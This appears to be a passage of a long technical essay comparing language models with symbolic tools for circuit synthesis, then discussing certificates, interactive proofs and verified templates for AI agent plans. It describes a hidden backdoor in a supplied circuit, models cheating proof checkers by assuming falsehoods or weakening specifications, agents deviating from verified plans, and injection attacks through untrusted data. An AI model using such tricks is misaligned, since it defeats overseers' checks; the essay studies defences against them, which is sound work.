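The results table in *Natural Synthesis* gives GPT-5 a score of "229/1586", taken from Egolf and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 on only 433 of the 1,586 specifications. Its success rate was therefore 53%, not 14%. The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks in the table, but still large.

Schmitt and colleagues attribute the gap to four differences in their own set-up, namely counterexamples, more reasoning, unrealizable specifications and Verilog. Their figures make it possible to test some of these explanations:

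- Counterexamples can't be the main reason, since GPT-5.5 solved 88% of the specifications before receiving any.
- More reasoning can't be the main reason either. At medium effort, the setting that Egolf and colleagues used for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 still solved 81% at its first attempt.
- Unrealizable specifications don't explain much. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5's first attempts solved 640 realizable specifications and 752 unrealizable ones. At most 834 of the 1,586 can then be realizable, so it solved at least 77% of those.

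The limit on output tokens also left 72 of GPT-5's answers unfinished, but even if all of them had been correct, its success rate would have been only 70%. That leaves the newer model and the output language as the most likely explanations. GPT-5 did much better in SMV than in AIGER, so the output language clearly matters. But neither study tested the same model in both SMV and Verilog, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using a model about eight months newer.

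### Have the models seen these problems before?

The competition's specifications are public, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini may have encountered many of them, or published designs for them, during training. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) describes the classes of problems added to the competition's library between 2018 and 2021. Arbiters and the AMBA bus, for instance, have appeared in research papers for well over a decade. Schmitt and colleagues removed all names, comments and descriptions from the specifications, but a model could still recognize the formulas.

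The reasoning experiment is some evidence against simple recall. A model that had memorized the solutions should write many of them immediately, yet GPT-5.5 solved only 8% without reasoning tokens. The competition's solutions are also in AIGER, so the models could not have copied them directly into Verilog. However, reasoning may also help a model adapt a design it partly remembers. A better test would use specifications that were unpublished when the models were trained, and neither study did this.

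Contamination would make the success rate a poor guide to how the models would do on an engineer's new specification. The accepted circuits would still be correct, because the model checker tested each one. Developers of symbolic tools measure their progress on the same library, so the tools' scores may be somewhat inflated too, although their algorithms can't have memorized a published design.

### Learning inside the algorithm

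SemML uses machine learning but keeps the correctness guarantee of a symbolic algorithm. Like ltlsynt, it translates the specification into an automaton and solves a parity game. Its translation labels each state with formulas that describe what the rest of the run must satisfy. A learned model uses these labels to predict which choices are likely to win, and SemML builds the corresponding parts of the automaton first. It repeatedly checks whether the part built so far is enough to determine the winner. A bad prediction makes the search longer but can't produce a wrong circuit, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

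*SemML* (Kretinsky, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool's first version won the competition's LTL realizability tracks, which Strix had dominated for years. Those tracks only require a tool to decide whether a suitable system exists. The synthesis track also requires it to build the system, and for that the first version used textbook methods that produced needlessly large circuits or failed on large problems.

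Křetínský and colleagues improved this part in SemML 2.0, presented in April 2026. They report that it solves significantly more of the 2025 specifications than ltlsynt, Strix or the first SemML, and is much faster. Schmitt and colleagues compared their models with the 2025 entrants, so the models' lead over the best symbolic tool may already be smaller than their table shows.

Symbolic tools also remain useful as components of other tools. For example, sweap, the synthesizer for integer problems, repeatedly calls a finite-state synthesizer as it refines its abstraction, and it can already use SemML for this. Over many calls, the difference between a few seconds and a few minutes per call adds up.

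### Designs for any number of clients

Each specification in the competition fixes the number of clients. An engineer would often prefer a single design that works for any number n, and Verilog allows a module to leave n as a parameter. Finding such a design is called parameterized synthesis, and it is undecidable for LTL. Schmitt and colleagues nevertheless tested their models on it, using 57 families of specifications from the competition.

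GPT-5.5 solved an average of 35.7 of the 57 families over three runs, and Gemini solved 35.0. Counterexamples raised Gemini's average to 38.3 but did not help GPT-5.5. When the researchers fixed n at the largest value in the competition, GPT-5.5 solved 41 and Gemini about 38, while ltlsynt and SemML solved 19 each. Leaving n open therefore made the task only slightly harder for the models.

But "solved" means less here than it does for a fixed n, because checking a design for every n is also undecidable in general. The researchers could only check particular values, up to the largest in the competition. Suppose an arbiter stores the number of the client whose turn it is in five bits. Five bits can identify only 32 clients, so the arbiter passes every check up to n = 32, but with 33 clients the last one never gets a turn. An engineer who knows how many clients a device will have can avoid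 this problem by checking the design at that number, if the check finishes.

### When the check doesn't finish

The model checker could not confirm 42 of ltlsynt's circuits within ten minutes, but they are still correct if ltlsynt has no relevant bug. GPT-5's 41 unconfirmed designs have no such assurance. Egolf and colleagues gave the model checker another ten minutes for each of them, and it timed out again on all 41. Many of these designs may be correct, but none has been proved correct.

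The same problem limits the results in *Natural Synthesis*. Schmitt and colleagues had the model checker examine each circuit one guarantee at a time to make checking easier, but a significant fraction of the specifications remained unsolved because the checker timed out. The models may therefore have found more correct designs than the 1,467 counted. A timeout also ends the repair process, since there is no counterexample to send back. Even the most successful models in these tests can't deliver a system that the checker is unable to verify. To overcome this limit, a more capable model would need more than a higher success rate. It would have to write designs that are easier to check or supply evidence that makes checking easier.

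Relying on the check alone also makes any gap in it more dangerous. An SMV design can reach a state with no next state. If every run gets stuck like this, the design has no infinite runs, so "every infinite run satisfies the specification" is trivially true. Egolf and colleagues used a setting that makes the model checker reject such designs. ltlsynt would never produce one, but a language model might, and if it retries until a design passes, it is likely to hit such a gap eventually.

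### Programs that come with a proof

A language model can also write the proof along with the program, so that the checker doesn't have to find one. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description and nobody proves it correct. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the program must add two binary numbers. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to have the right value. The model has to write both the addition procedure and a proof that it always meets these conditions.

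They tested nine models on tasks in three languages. In Dafny and Verus, an SMT solver proves the small steps automatically, but the model has to supply hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the model directs the proof itself. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and received the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
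| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

No single model achieved the paper's headline figures, which are in the last column. But the models date from 2025, and success rates have probably risen since.

Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between languages. Dafny uses mathematical integers, while Verus programs use the processor's integers, so a Verus proof must also show that no number becomes too large to store. They suspect that models learned Lean mainly from mathematical proofs, not proofs about programs. People working in Lean also see the proof's state after every step, whereas the models received feedback only after each complete attempt.

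A model can bypass a proof checker by assuming something false, which lets it prove anything, or by weakening the output condition until it requires nothing. The researchers wrote scripts to block these tricks and found no others when they inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand. However, about 9% of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Programs that met these specifications did not always do what was originally intended.

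The models wrote programs easily and had more trouble with the proofs. On DafnyBench, an older benchmark where models are given the program and write only the proof, the best success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. When Bursuc and colleagues removed the programs from tasks in that benchmark, so that the model had to write both, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67%. The tasks and prompts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, Dijkstra expected developing a program and its proof together to be easier than proving a finished program correct, and these figures give no sign of that for language models.

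## Is producing a correct system easier than checking a given one?

Theory gives two answers that seem to conflict. For LTL specifications, producing a correct system is harder than checking a given one. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, while synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. Since some problems in 2EXPTIME provably lie outside PSPACE, no algorithm can solve LTL synthesis in polynomial space.

Writing a program that halts is easier than checking whether a given program halts. Anyone can write a program that prints a word and stops, but no program can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a program H could. One could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to predict whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H predicts that p halts, and halts if H predicts that p loops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H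 predicts, so H is wrong about D.

### Four different tasks

The conflict disappears when we write down exactly what each task starts from and who chooses it.

| Task | Starting point | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve any specification | any LTL formula φ | a system that satisfies φ, or the answer that none exists | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Check any system against any specification | any φ and any system M | whether M satisfies φ | PSPACE-complete |
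| Produce one example | a fixed property, such as "halts" | one program with that property, which the producer chooses | trivial for "halts" |
| Judge any object | a fixed property and any program | whether the program has the property | impossible for "halts" |

Synthesis is at least as hard as model checking because a specification can contain a complete description of a system. To check whether a circuit M satisfies a property φ, we can treat M's memory bits as outputs and write a formula that requires them to start with M's initial values and always follow M's update rules. Only a machine that behaves like M satisfies this formula, so the formula "and" φ is realizable exactly when M satisfies φ. A synthesis algorithm can therefore be used for model checking. No general method can produce programs from arbitrary specifications, because a specification could require a program that prints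 the right answer to "Does program p halt?"

The arbiter is a finite example of the opposite case. An engineer can satisfy its fixed three-line specification with one memory bit that alternates the grants. Suppose a supplier instead delivers a circuit with 100 extra memory bits. This circuit also alternates the grants, but it updates the extra bits by a complicated rule and turns on both grants if those bits ever reach a certain pattern. The checker has to determine whether they ever reach that pattern, out of about 10³⁰ possible ones. The extra bits could simulate a small computer, with the forbidden pattern as its halting state, so judging an arbitrary arbiter is a halting problem with limited memory. An algorithm can solve it, but every known one takes exponential time in the worst case.

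### Wentworth and Christiano

The question also matters to people who delegate work and have to judge the results. John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), disagree about whether people can delegate alignment research to AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement to whether checking work is easier than producing it. As he understands it, Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which would make delegation workable. Wentworth thinks the person delegating often can't tell good work from bad.

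Wentworth argues that people believe checking is easy because they are thinking about the wrong problems. They often have in mind the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture only means that some of those solutions are hard to find. It doesn't cover problems outside NP. He gives halting as an example, since it is easy to write a program that halts but impossible in general to check whether a given program does.

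Christiano replied that the person delegating doesn't have to judge every possible object. If he asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller one. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he can ask for one that obviously halts. He will reject some correct objects this way, but that does little harm when the producer can easily make a clearer one.

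Wentworth replied that verification has to work for any input, and an adversary will look for the inputs on which it fails. Sending back unclear work doesn't help against work that looks clear but contains a hidden flaw. He considers it easier to write secure software than to verify that given software is secure. Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is harder, but argued that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so other AI systems could help people by looking for flaws. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

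An arbiter with a back door shows the limits of Christiano's proposal. Suppose the circuit computes a cryptographic hash of the last 128 steps of requests and turns on both grants if the result matches a stored value. Its builder may know a sequence of requests that triggers this violation, and anyone given the sequence can confirm the flaw in 128 steps. Without the sequence, a second AI system could point to the suspicious part of the circuit but probably couldn't find a run that triggers the violation. An arbiter has no use for a hash function, so the customer can still reject the circuit, but only if they know enough about arbiters to find the hash function suspicious.

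The customer can avoid relying on such judgement by accepting an arbiter only if it comes with a formal proof that it never grants both clients at once. If a violation is possible, no valid proof exists, however clever the supplier is. A reader commenting on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests asking AI systems for such proofs, and expects this to help more with theoretical work than with physical objects. The specification would still have to include everything the customer cares about, because a proof can't rule out a flaw that nobody thought to forbid. Wentworth argues in the post that most household goods have flaws that buyers never notice.

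Another comment on the post observes that a producer can stay within a part of the domain it understands well, while a verifier may have to deal with "all sorts of crazy inputs". But a verifier can often restrict what it accepts. Many websites let users write in a simple markup language instead of HTML, because it is hard to tell whether arbitrary HTML is harmless. Similarly, a plan checker could accept only plans assembled from a fixed library. Requiring a proof also restricts the inputs, since it excludes every system that its producer doesn't understand well enough to prove correct.

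### An invariant for the arbiter

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Someone who made it by multiplying 89 and 97 already knows the factors, but someone given only the product has to find them. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do that on today's computers. If the producer supplies the factors, however, a computer can quickly multiply them and confirm that both are prime. The factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a claim easy to check.

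For a safety property, an inductive invariant can serve as the certificate. This is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. Every initial state is in the set.
2. Every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set, whatever the inputs are.
3. No state in the set violates the safety property.

Take an arbiter with two memory bits, t₁ and t₂, which show which client has a token. At the start t₁ is on and t₂ is off, and the two bits swap values at every step. The grants are

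g₁ = t₁ ∧ r₁ and g₂ = t₂ ∧ r₂,

so a client gets a grant if it has the token and is making a request. We again assume that clients hold their requests until they get a grant.

The property "never grant both" is true of this arbiter, but it can't serve as its own invariant. In a state where both token bits are on and neither client is making a request, there are no grants, so the property holds. At the next step both bits are still on, and if both clients now make a request, both get a grant. The arbiter never reaches such a state, but the property alone doesn't rule it out.

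The stronger statement "exactly one token bit is on" passes all three checks. It is true at the start, and swapping the bits doesn't change how many are on. Since a grant requires a token, one token allows at most one grant.

The argument is the same for 100 clients in a ring, with each token bit moving one place at every step. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of token bits, but each check concerns only a single state or step, so a SAT solver can handle it without following a long run. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) verifies an invariant with three such SAT checks. Its full method adds three more SAT checks and a quick structural check, because the invariant belongs to an auxiliary circuit, and the method must show that this circuit covers everything the original can do.

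Proving liveness requires a ranking function, a number that measures how far the system is from doing what it must eventually do. For a waiting client in the ring, this can be the number of steps until the token arrives, which is at most 99 and falls by one at every step. When it reaches 0, the client has the token and, by assumption, is still requesting, so it gets the grant. The proof also relies on the invariant, because in a ring with no token no client would ever get a grant.

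### By-products of synthesis

Jacobs and Bloem argue that constructing some form of ranking function is essentially the hardest part of verifying liveness, and they suggest that synthesizers supply one with their output. When a synthesizer finishes, it often has the material for a certificate, such as the winning region of a safety game, the rounds of the middle loop in GR(1), or the numbering from bounded synthesis.

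A checker can use information from the synthesis tool without relying on it to be correct. In the safety track of the 2017 synthesis competition, tools could submit an invariant with each circuit. *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (Jacobs, Basset et al., 2017) explains that the organizers ran full model checking if the invariant check was inconclusive. A wrong invariant could therefore waste time, but it couldn't get a wrong circuit accepted.

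If a correct system comes without a certificate, the checker has to find an argument for its correctness or explore the reachable states. The designer of the ring arbiter knows that there is one token. Suppose an optimizer then replaces the stored token bits with complicated combinations of them. The grants stay the same, but a checker that receives only the final circuit, without the designer's explanation, no longer has an obvious invariant to try.

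Jacobs and Bloem found in preliminary experiments for a planned GR(1) track that model checking the synthesized systems often took much longer than producing them, so the organizers could not have verified every solution. The model checkers were designed for pure safety or general LTL specifications, and one built for GR(1) might have done better. In the 2016 LTL track, model checking was inconclusive for 20 of one tool's 153 solutions, while all solutions from the other two tools passed.

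### Certificates from any producer

A verifier can produce a certificate of correctness without a synthesizer. This certificate, called a correctness witness, records the verifier's argument, typically its invariants, so that another program can check the verdict. According to *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026), the annual competitions for software verification and hardware model checking both require tools to produce witnesses, although researchers still disagree about the best formats.

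The hardware competition recently made certificates mandatory. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participating tools produced compact, correct certificates that took little extra effort to check. The winner also outperformed the best earlier tools, which had not produced certificates. This is good evidence that requiring certificates need not hold tools back, at least on the kinds of circuits in the competition.

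Checking a certificate can, however, take longer than finding the answer. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) selected cases from the 2024 competition as test problems for SAT solvers. In one of them, the model checker rIC3 reached its verdict in 823 seconds, but the older SAT solver MiniSat took more than ten hours for a single check of the certificate. Because the cases were selected, they don't show how common this is.

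Certificates can also be too large to use. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) notes that some proofs from SAT solvers run to petabytes. Better proof formats may shrink some certificates, but probably not all. If every unsatisfiable Boolean formula had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most theorists doubt. The same limit applies to model checking, which includes Boolean unsatisfiability as a special case.

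### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

A checker can sometimes avoid reading a huge certificate by asking the producer random questions. Suppose the producer, called the prover, claims that two networks differ in structure, not just in their node names. The checker, called the verifier, secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its node names, shows the result to the prover, and asks which network it came from. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If the structures are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

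A theorem from around 1990, IP = PSPACE, shows that every problem in PSPACE, including LTL model checking, has an interactive protocol in which the verifier needs only polynomial time. But the prover in the standard protocols works through every combination of values, which is far too slow. Couillard and colleagues found a protocol whose prover can use decision diagrams, as practical tools do.

Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, applied the idea to model checking for CTL, a temporal logic that can also describe branching futures. After solving a problem, the prover sends the verifier a list of the operations it performed and its claims about the results. The protocol represents each Boolean function as a polynomial, so that x₁ ∨ x₂ becomes

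x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

This gives the usual values when x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also ask about other values, which it picks at random from about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. Two different low-degree polynomials have the same value at very few of these points, so a false claim almost always leads to an answer that the verifier can refute.

In the experiments, the prover had up to 15 minutes per problem, and the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds. The chance of accepting a wrong result was never more than about one in four million, even against a malicious prover. But iSMC took on average about six times as long as the standard model checker NuSMV to solve a problem. The list of operations can also become exponentially long in the worst case, and the verifier has to go through all of it.

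This protocol partly addresses Wentworth's concern about adversaries. A weak verifier can safely use a much more powerful prover that it doesn't trust, provided it has the system and a formal specification. The protocol doesn't help with vague requests, because the verifier has no formal claim to question the prover about.

### Does construction avoid the cost?

Constructing a correct system has a clear advantage over checking an arbitrary finished one, because the synthesizer already has an argument for correctness that a checker would have to find again. Most verification after the fact starts without such an argument. In *Natural Synthesis*, for example, the language models supplied circuits without invariants, so the model checker had to verify them unaided.

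Synthesis has a smaller advantage when the alternative is a producer who must deliver a certificate with each system. An engineer who designs the ring arbiter around its single token can write the invariant in one line. A checker then does the same work as it would for a synthesized arbiter with the same invariant.

The remaining difficulty is finding a design together with its proof. A synthesizer does this automatically but may need doubly exponential time. People and language models can sometimes find a good design much faster, but they may be unable to prove it correct, as happened with language models on the vericoding benchmark. A customer who insists on certificates will therefore reject some correct systems.

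Synthesis has little advantage over checking if the synthesizer discards its evidence that the system is correct. The 42 ltlsynt circuits that Egolf and colleagues could not confirm all came from winning strategies, and certificates extracted from those strategies might have made the circuits checkable. But the competition's format for LTL solutions requires only the circuit.

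## What do verified templates save, and what do they exclude?

A certificate shows that one particular system is correct, so the next system needs a certificate of its own. A verified template lets many systems share one proof, a theorem of the form

for every filling F, if C(F) holds, then K[F] satisfies φ.

K[F] is the template K with its open parts filled by F, and φ is the specification. C is a side condition that should be much easier to check than φ. Anyone who later writes a filling only has to check C, because the theorem then implies that K[F] satisfies φ.

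The arbiter template leaves open only the rule for moving the turn. For the property "never grant both clients at once", C requires this rule to select one client at each step.

*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same scheme to programs that AI agents write. The agent writes code to fill a hole in an otherwise fixed program. The code needs a capability, such as a file handle or a network socket, to affect anything outside the program. If no network capability is in scope at the hole, no code that fills it can use the network. The side condition is that the code passes the type checker. A synthesizer that searches for ways to fill a sketch has no such theorem, so it must recheck the whole program for each filling.

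### When a template pays

Suppose it costs T to prove the template, s to establish the side condition for one plan, and v to verify one plan in full without the template. For n plans, the template pays if

T + n·s < n·v, or equivalently n > T / (v − s), provided that s is less than v.

Suppose proving the template correct takes 200 hours, checking the side condition for each plan takes six minutes, and fully verifying a plan without the template takes 10 hours. The template saves time from the 21st plan on. For 1,000 plans, it reduces the work from 10,000 hours to 300.

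This assumes that every useful plan fits the template. If only a share p of them does, someone has to verify the others in full or give them up. Verifying them adds (1 − p)·n·v, so the condition becomes

T + n·s < p·n·v.

| Share of the 1,000 plans that fit | Hours with the template | Hours without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 2,300 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 5,300 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 9,300 | 10,000 |
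| 2% | 10,100 | 10,000 |

The plans outside the template soon account for most of the work. When the template covers 80% of plans, the rest take 2,000 of the 2,300 hours, and even a template that took no time to prove or check could not reduce the work by more than a factor of five.

Giving up the plans that the template excludes keeps the work at 300 hours but loses whatever those plans were worth. This is sensible for a plan worth less than the 10 hours it would take to verify. A template that excludes only 1% of plans can still be a poor choice if that 1% includes the emergency procedures.

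### Chaining proved motions

The verification effort v usually varies from plan to plan. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model checking language models' plans becomes intractable as the plans get longer and their vocabulary grows. Templates therefore help most when short, already verified pieces can be joined into long plans.

In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) do this for robots. For each motion, such as a left turn, they compute a controller and a "funnel", a set of states F(t) for each moment t of the motion. A state includes the robot's position, orientation and speeds. If the robot starts in the inlet F(0), the controller keeps it in F(t) until the motion ends, despite any disturbance within stated limits, such as a gust of wind.

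The funnel contains the states where V(t, x) ≤ ρ(t). The function V measures how far the state x is from the intended path, and ρ sets the limit. The robot can't leave the funnel if V grows more slowly than ρ whenever the two are equal. After approximating the robot's equations of motion by polynomials, Majumdar and Tedrake can write this condition as a claim that certain polynomials are never negative. A computer can prove such a claim by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares, for example

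x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y².

Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the method may fail to prove that a safe motion is safe.

One motion may follow another if the first funnel ends inside the inlet of the second:

F₁(t₁) ⊆ F₂(0), where t₁ is the time at which the first motion ends.

An aircraft in this model flies the same way everywhere in the room, so the planner can shift the second funnel to the aircraft's current position. Only the other parts of the state, such as speed and tilt, have to match. A computer checks every pair of motions in advance. If a library has 20 motions and each can follow any of the 20, 400 checks cover all 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) sequences of ten motions.

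During the flight, the planner only has to check that the current state is in the funnel's inlet and that the shifted funnel touches no obstacle. In a simulation of a ground vehicle, it could check the entire library about 50 times a second. If no funnel passes, the robot performs a failsafe manoeuvre, such as stopping or hovering.

| Robot | Motions in the library | Computing time per funnel |
|---|---|---|
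| Ground vehicle (simulated) | 20 | 5–10 minutes |
| Quadrotor (simulated) | 21 | 20–25 minutes |
| Small airplane (real) | 40 | about 1 hour |

Left and right turns mirror each other, so computing half of the airplane's funnels was enough. If each computation took an hour, the whole library took about 20 hours.

Majumdar and Tedrake flew the airplane through one funnel 30 times from different starting states, and it stayed inside every time. They then set up 15 obstacle courses and gave the planner the obstacles' positions only after launch. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the airplane's 44 cm wingspan. The airplane completed 14 of the courses and clipped a pole on the other.

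In that failure, the planner had chosen an aggressive motion that exceeded the limits of the control surfaces. Majumdar and Tedrake could have included these limits in the proof, but left them out to save computing time. They also ignored uncertainty in their model of the airplane and used an approximation that samples each motion at ten moments. The 30 test flights are therefore an important part of the case for safety, along with the proof.

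The library rules out any route that needs a motion it doesn't contain, even if that motion would be safe. Majumdar and Tedrake found that the quadrotor can still fly forever without a collision if the obstacles are small enough and far enough apart that some funnel always fits between them. A wall across its path violates these conditions. The conditions are environment assumptions that a designer can compare with the places where the robot will fly.

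Funnels can also help a planner choose better among the motions that remain. In one simulation, the vehicle could go straight between two obstacles or swerve around them. The swerve, as planned, stayed farther from the obstacles but was more sensitive to disturbances, and only the straight path was provably safe. On 100 random courses, the planner with funnels clearly outperformed one that used the same motions but maximized the distance to obstacles.

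### Languages built for checking

A restricted language is a template on a larger scale. Its grammar fixes what a program can look like, and one theorem covers every program the grammar allows.

Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, is a language for access policies, which are rules about who may do what to which resource. In a to-do-list application, for instance, one policy forbids interns from creating lists. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the designers shaped the language so that logical formulas can represent its policies exactly. A compiler produces these formulas for an SMT solver, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the encoding as sound, complete and decidable. If an administrator rewrites a set of policies, the solver can determine whether any request would now get a different answer, without missing differences or raising false alarms.

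Cedar has no general loops or recursion, because they would make such questions undecidable. This excludes little, since access rules rarely need them. The designers also modelled the language in the proof assistant Lean and proved important properties of the design, so policy authors don't have to prove them again.

Cedar policies can still go wrong in ways their authors don't expect. If a policy causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that policy, so a rule meant to forbid something fails to do so. A type-checking validator helps authors find such mistakes beforehand.

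Plans for AI agents are harder to restrict without losing something useful. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) requires a language model to write its plan as a set of states connected by tool calls and conditions. Before any tool runs, the verifier Dafny checks that every call meets the tool's input conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. One example plan looks up an airline reservation, checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. Dafny rejects this plan because the policy also requires a check that the customer has not already flown.

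Standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding, are sub-plans with their own proofs. A larger plan relies only on what each sub-plan guarantees, just as a chain of robot motions relies only on each motion's inlet and outlet. In airline tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning rounds with sub-plans produced a plan that passed within the eight retries allowed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

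He and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had the same tools and policy but no enforcement. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, their percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Tasks | Free agent: completed | Free agent: completed without a violation | SOTERIA: completed, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 32 | 26 | 44 |
| Retail (114) | 61 | 53 | 103 |
| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 13 | 5 | 8 |

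In the last row, SOTERIA completed five fewer tasks than the free agent. But the free agent violated the specification in eight of the 13 it completed, so SOTERIA did better by the stricter standard here too. In the other two rows, the plans helped the agent complete its tasks. The gains there may have been so large because airlines and shops have standard procedures that a library can capture.

Proving the plan correct did not prevent violations by itself, because the model that carries out the plan can deviate from it. With verified plans and sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks. He and colleagues reduced this to zero by adding a monitor that blocks offending calls, much as a shield overrides unsafe actions. But a monitor can't force an agent to do something later, such as reading a file back after writing it. A verified plan includes that step on every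 path to completion.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a plan language that excludes much more. It has six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, having an isolated language model process text, displaying output, branching and looping. It has no arithmetic and no user-defined functions. The planner writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data for the task. A checker then traces where each piece of data will go and labels it by how secret and how trustworthy it is. A step's result is as secret as its most secret input and only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy one. If untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan.

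With this check turned on, the share of tasks solved fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the check stopped about 53% of trials. Many legitimate tasks need the flows it forbids. To pay an invoice, an agent has to take the account number from a document that someone else wrote, and the labels are the same whether the invoice is genuine or forged. SPA also never lets the planner revise a rejected plan, because attackers could exploit the feedback. He et al. allowed revisions, which may explain part of the difference.

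The check's measured benefit was small. Four of 949 attacks succeeded without it, and none succeeded with it. Writing the plan before reading untrusted data had apparently already blocked almost all the attacks, although Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks hardly tested the threat of malicious data stored for later use. Both configurations used the same plan language, so the tasks were lost because of the flow rule, not because plans had only six kinds of step.

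*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restricts the language far less. Its agents write ordinary Scala, without features such as unchecked type casts and reflection that would let code bypass the type checker. Secret documents stay in a container that accepts only functions without side effects. An agent can count the words in a secret contract, but the count stays in the container, and the compiler rejects code that would send the contract over the network. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance.

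Their guarantee is also weaker than SOTERIA's. The agent's code can't leak the contract, but it may still summarize it wrongly. Restrictions seem to rule out few useful programs when the property concerns only what a program can access. They rule out more when the checker can't distinguish good plans from bad ones, as with the two invoices.

### How long can a program get?

A restricted language can exclude a behaviour or only require a longer program for it. In SPA's language, a value computed inside a branch is not available after the branch ends. If a later step needs the value, the planner can copy that step into both branches. If ten two-way choices in a row require this copying, the last step appears 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times, unless a tool can make the choices instead.

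Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some programs must be arbitrarily longer in a language where every program halts than in an unrestricted language. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), a blog post about this result, states it roughly as follows. For any language L in which every program halts and any computable growth function f, such as f(m) = 2^m, there is a function whose shortest program in L is longer than f(m), where m is the length of a program for it in an unrestricted language.

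One way to see this is to write a program P, in the unrestricted language, that disagrees with every reasonably short program in L:

1. P contains a number m, large enough that the whole text of P, including the digits of m, has at most m characters.
2. P lists all programs in L with at most f(m) characters and calls them Q₁, …, Qₖ.
3. If the input is a number i from 1 to k, P runs Qᵢ on i and returns the result plus 1. For any other input, P returns 0.

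P always halts because every program in L does. Its output on input i differs from that of Qᵢ, so none of the listed programs computes the same function. A longer program in L can, because P outputs something other than 0 on only finitely many inputs, and a table can list them. If f(m) = 2^m and P needs 1,000 characters plus the four digits of m = 2,000, the shortest equivalent program in L has more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ characters.

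Nobody needs this function, and according to the post, one can always argue that bad cases won't arise in practice. The post therefore also includes a more ordinary problem, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The simplest program keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger. From 12 and 8 it gets 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, so the answer is 4. The program must stop because the sum of the two numbers keeps falling.

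Gödel's T, a language in which every program halts, allows only loops that count down by one, so the programmer can't use this argument directly. The programmer can instead add a counter that starts at 12 + 8 = 20 and falls by one in each round, although three rounds are enough. This makes the proof of halting part of the code and slows the program down.

The alternative is to keep the proof outside the code, as the proof system NuPRL does. One could define a language in which each entry pairs an ordinary program with a proof, in some fixed formal system, that the program meets its specification. A proof checker would decide which pairs are valid. This language would include every program that post hoc verification could certify in the same formal system, because certifying a program means finding such a proof.

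Blum's theorem still applies to these pairs if the proof counts towards the length, but it no longer shows a loss compared with post hoc verification. Let the specification be "halts on every input", and let P list all valid pairs with at most f(m) characters. If P and a proof that it halts fitted within that length, P would be on its own list and, on the corresponding input, would have to return its own result plus 1, which is impossible. Any such proof is therefore too long for anyone to write down, including an engineer verifying P after the fact.

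So correctness by construction need not exclude any system that verification would have allowed. But the language of pairs doesn't save much. Its share p is as large as it can be, but each plan needs its own proof, which brings s close to v. A template keeps s small by fixing the safety argument in advance, which excludes plans that are safe for some other reason. GR(1) involves a similar trade-off, giving up some properties for a faster algorithm.

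### When better plans need a larger library

A library that fits today's plans may fit a better planner's plans less well. If the better planner's advantage lies in plans that the library can't express, someone has to extend the library and prove each addition. Suppose an addition costs A and a fraction q of new plans need one. Once the original template is finished, the average cost per plan is

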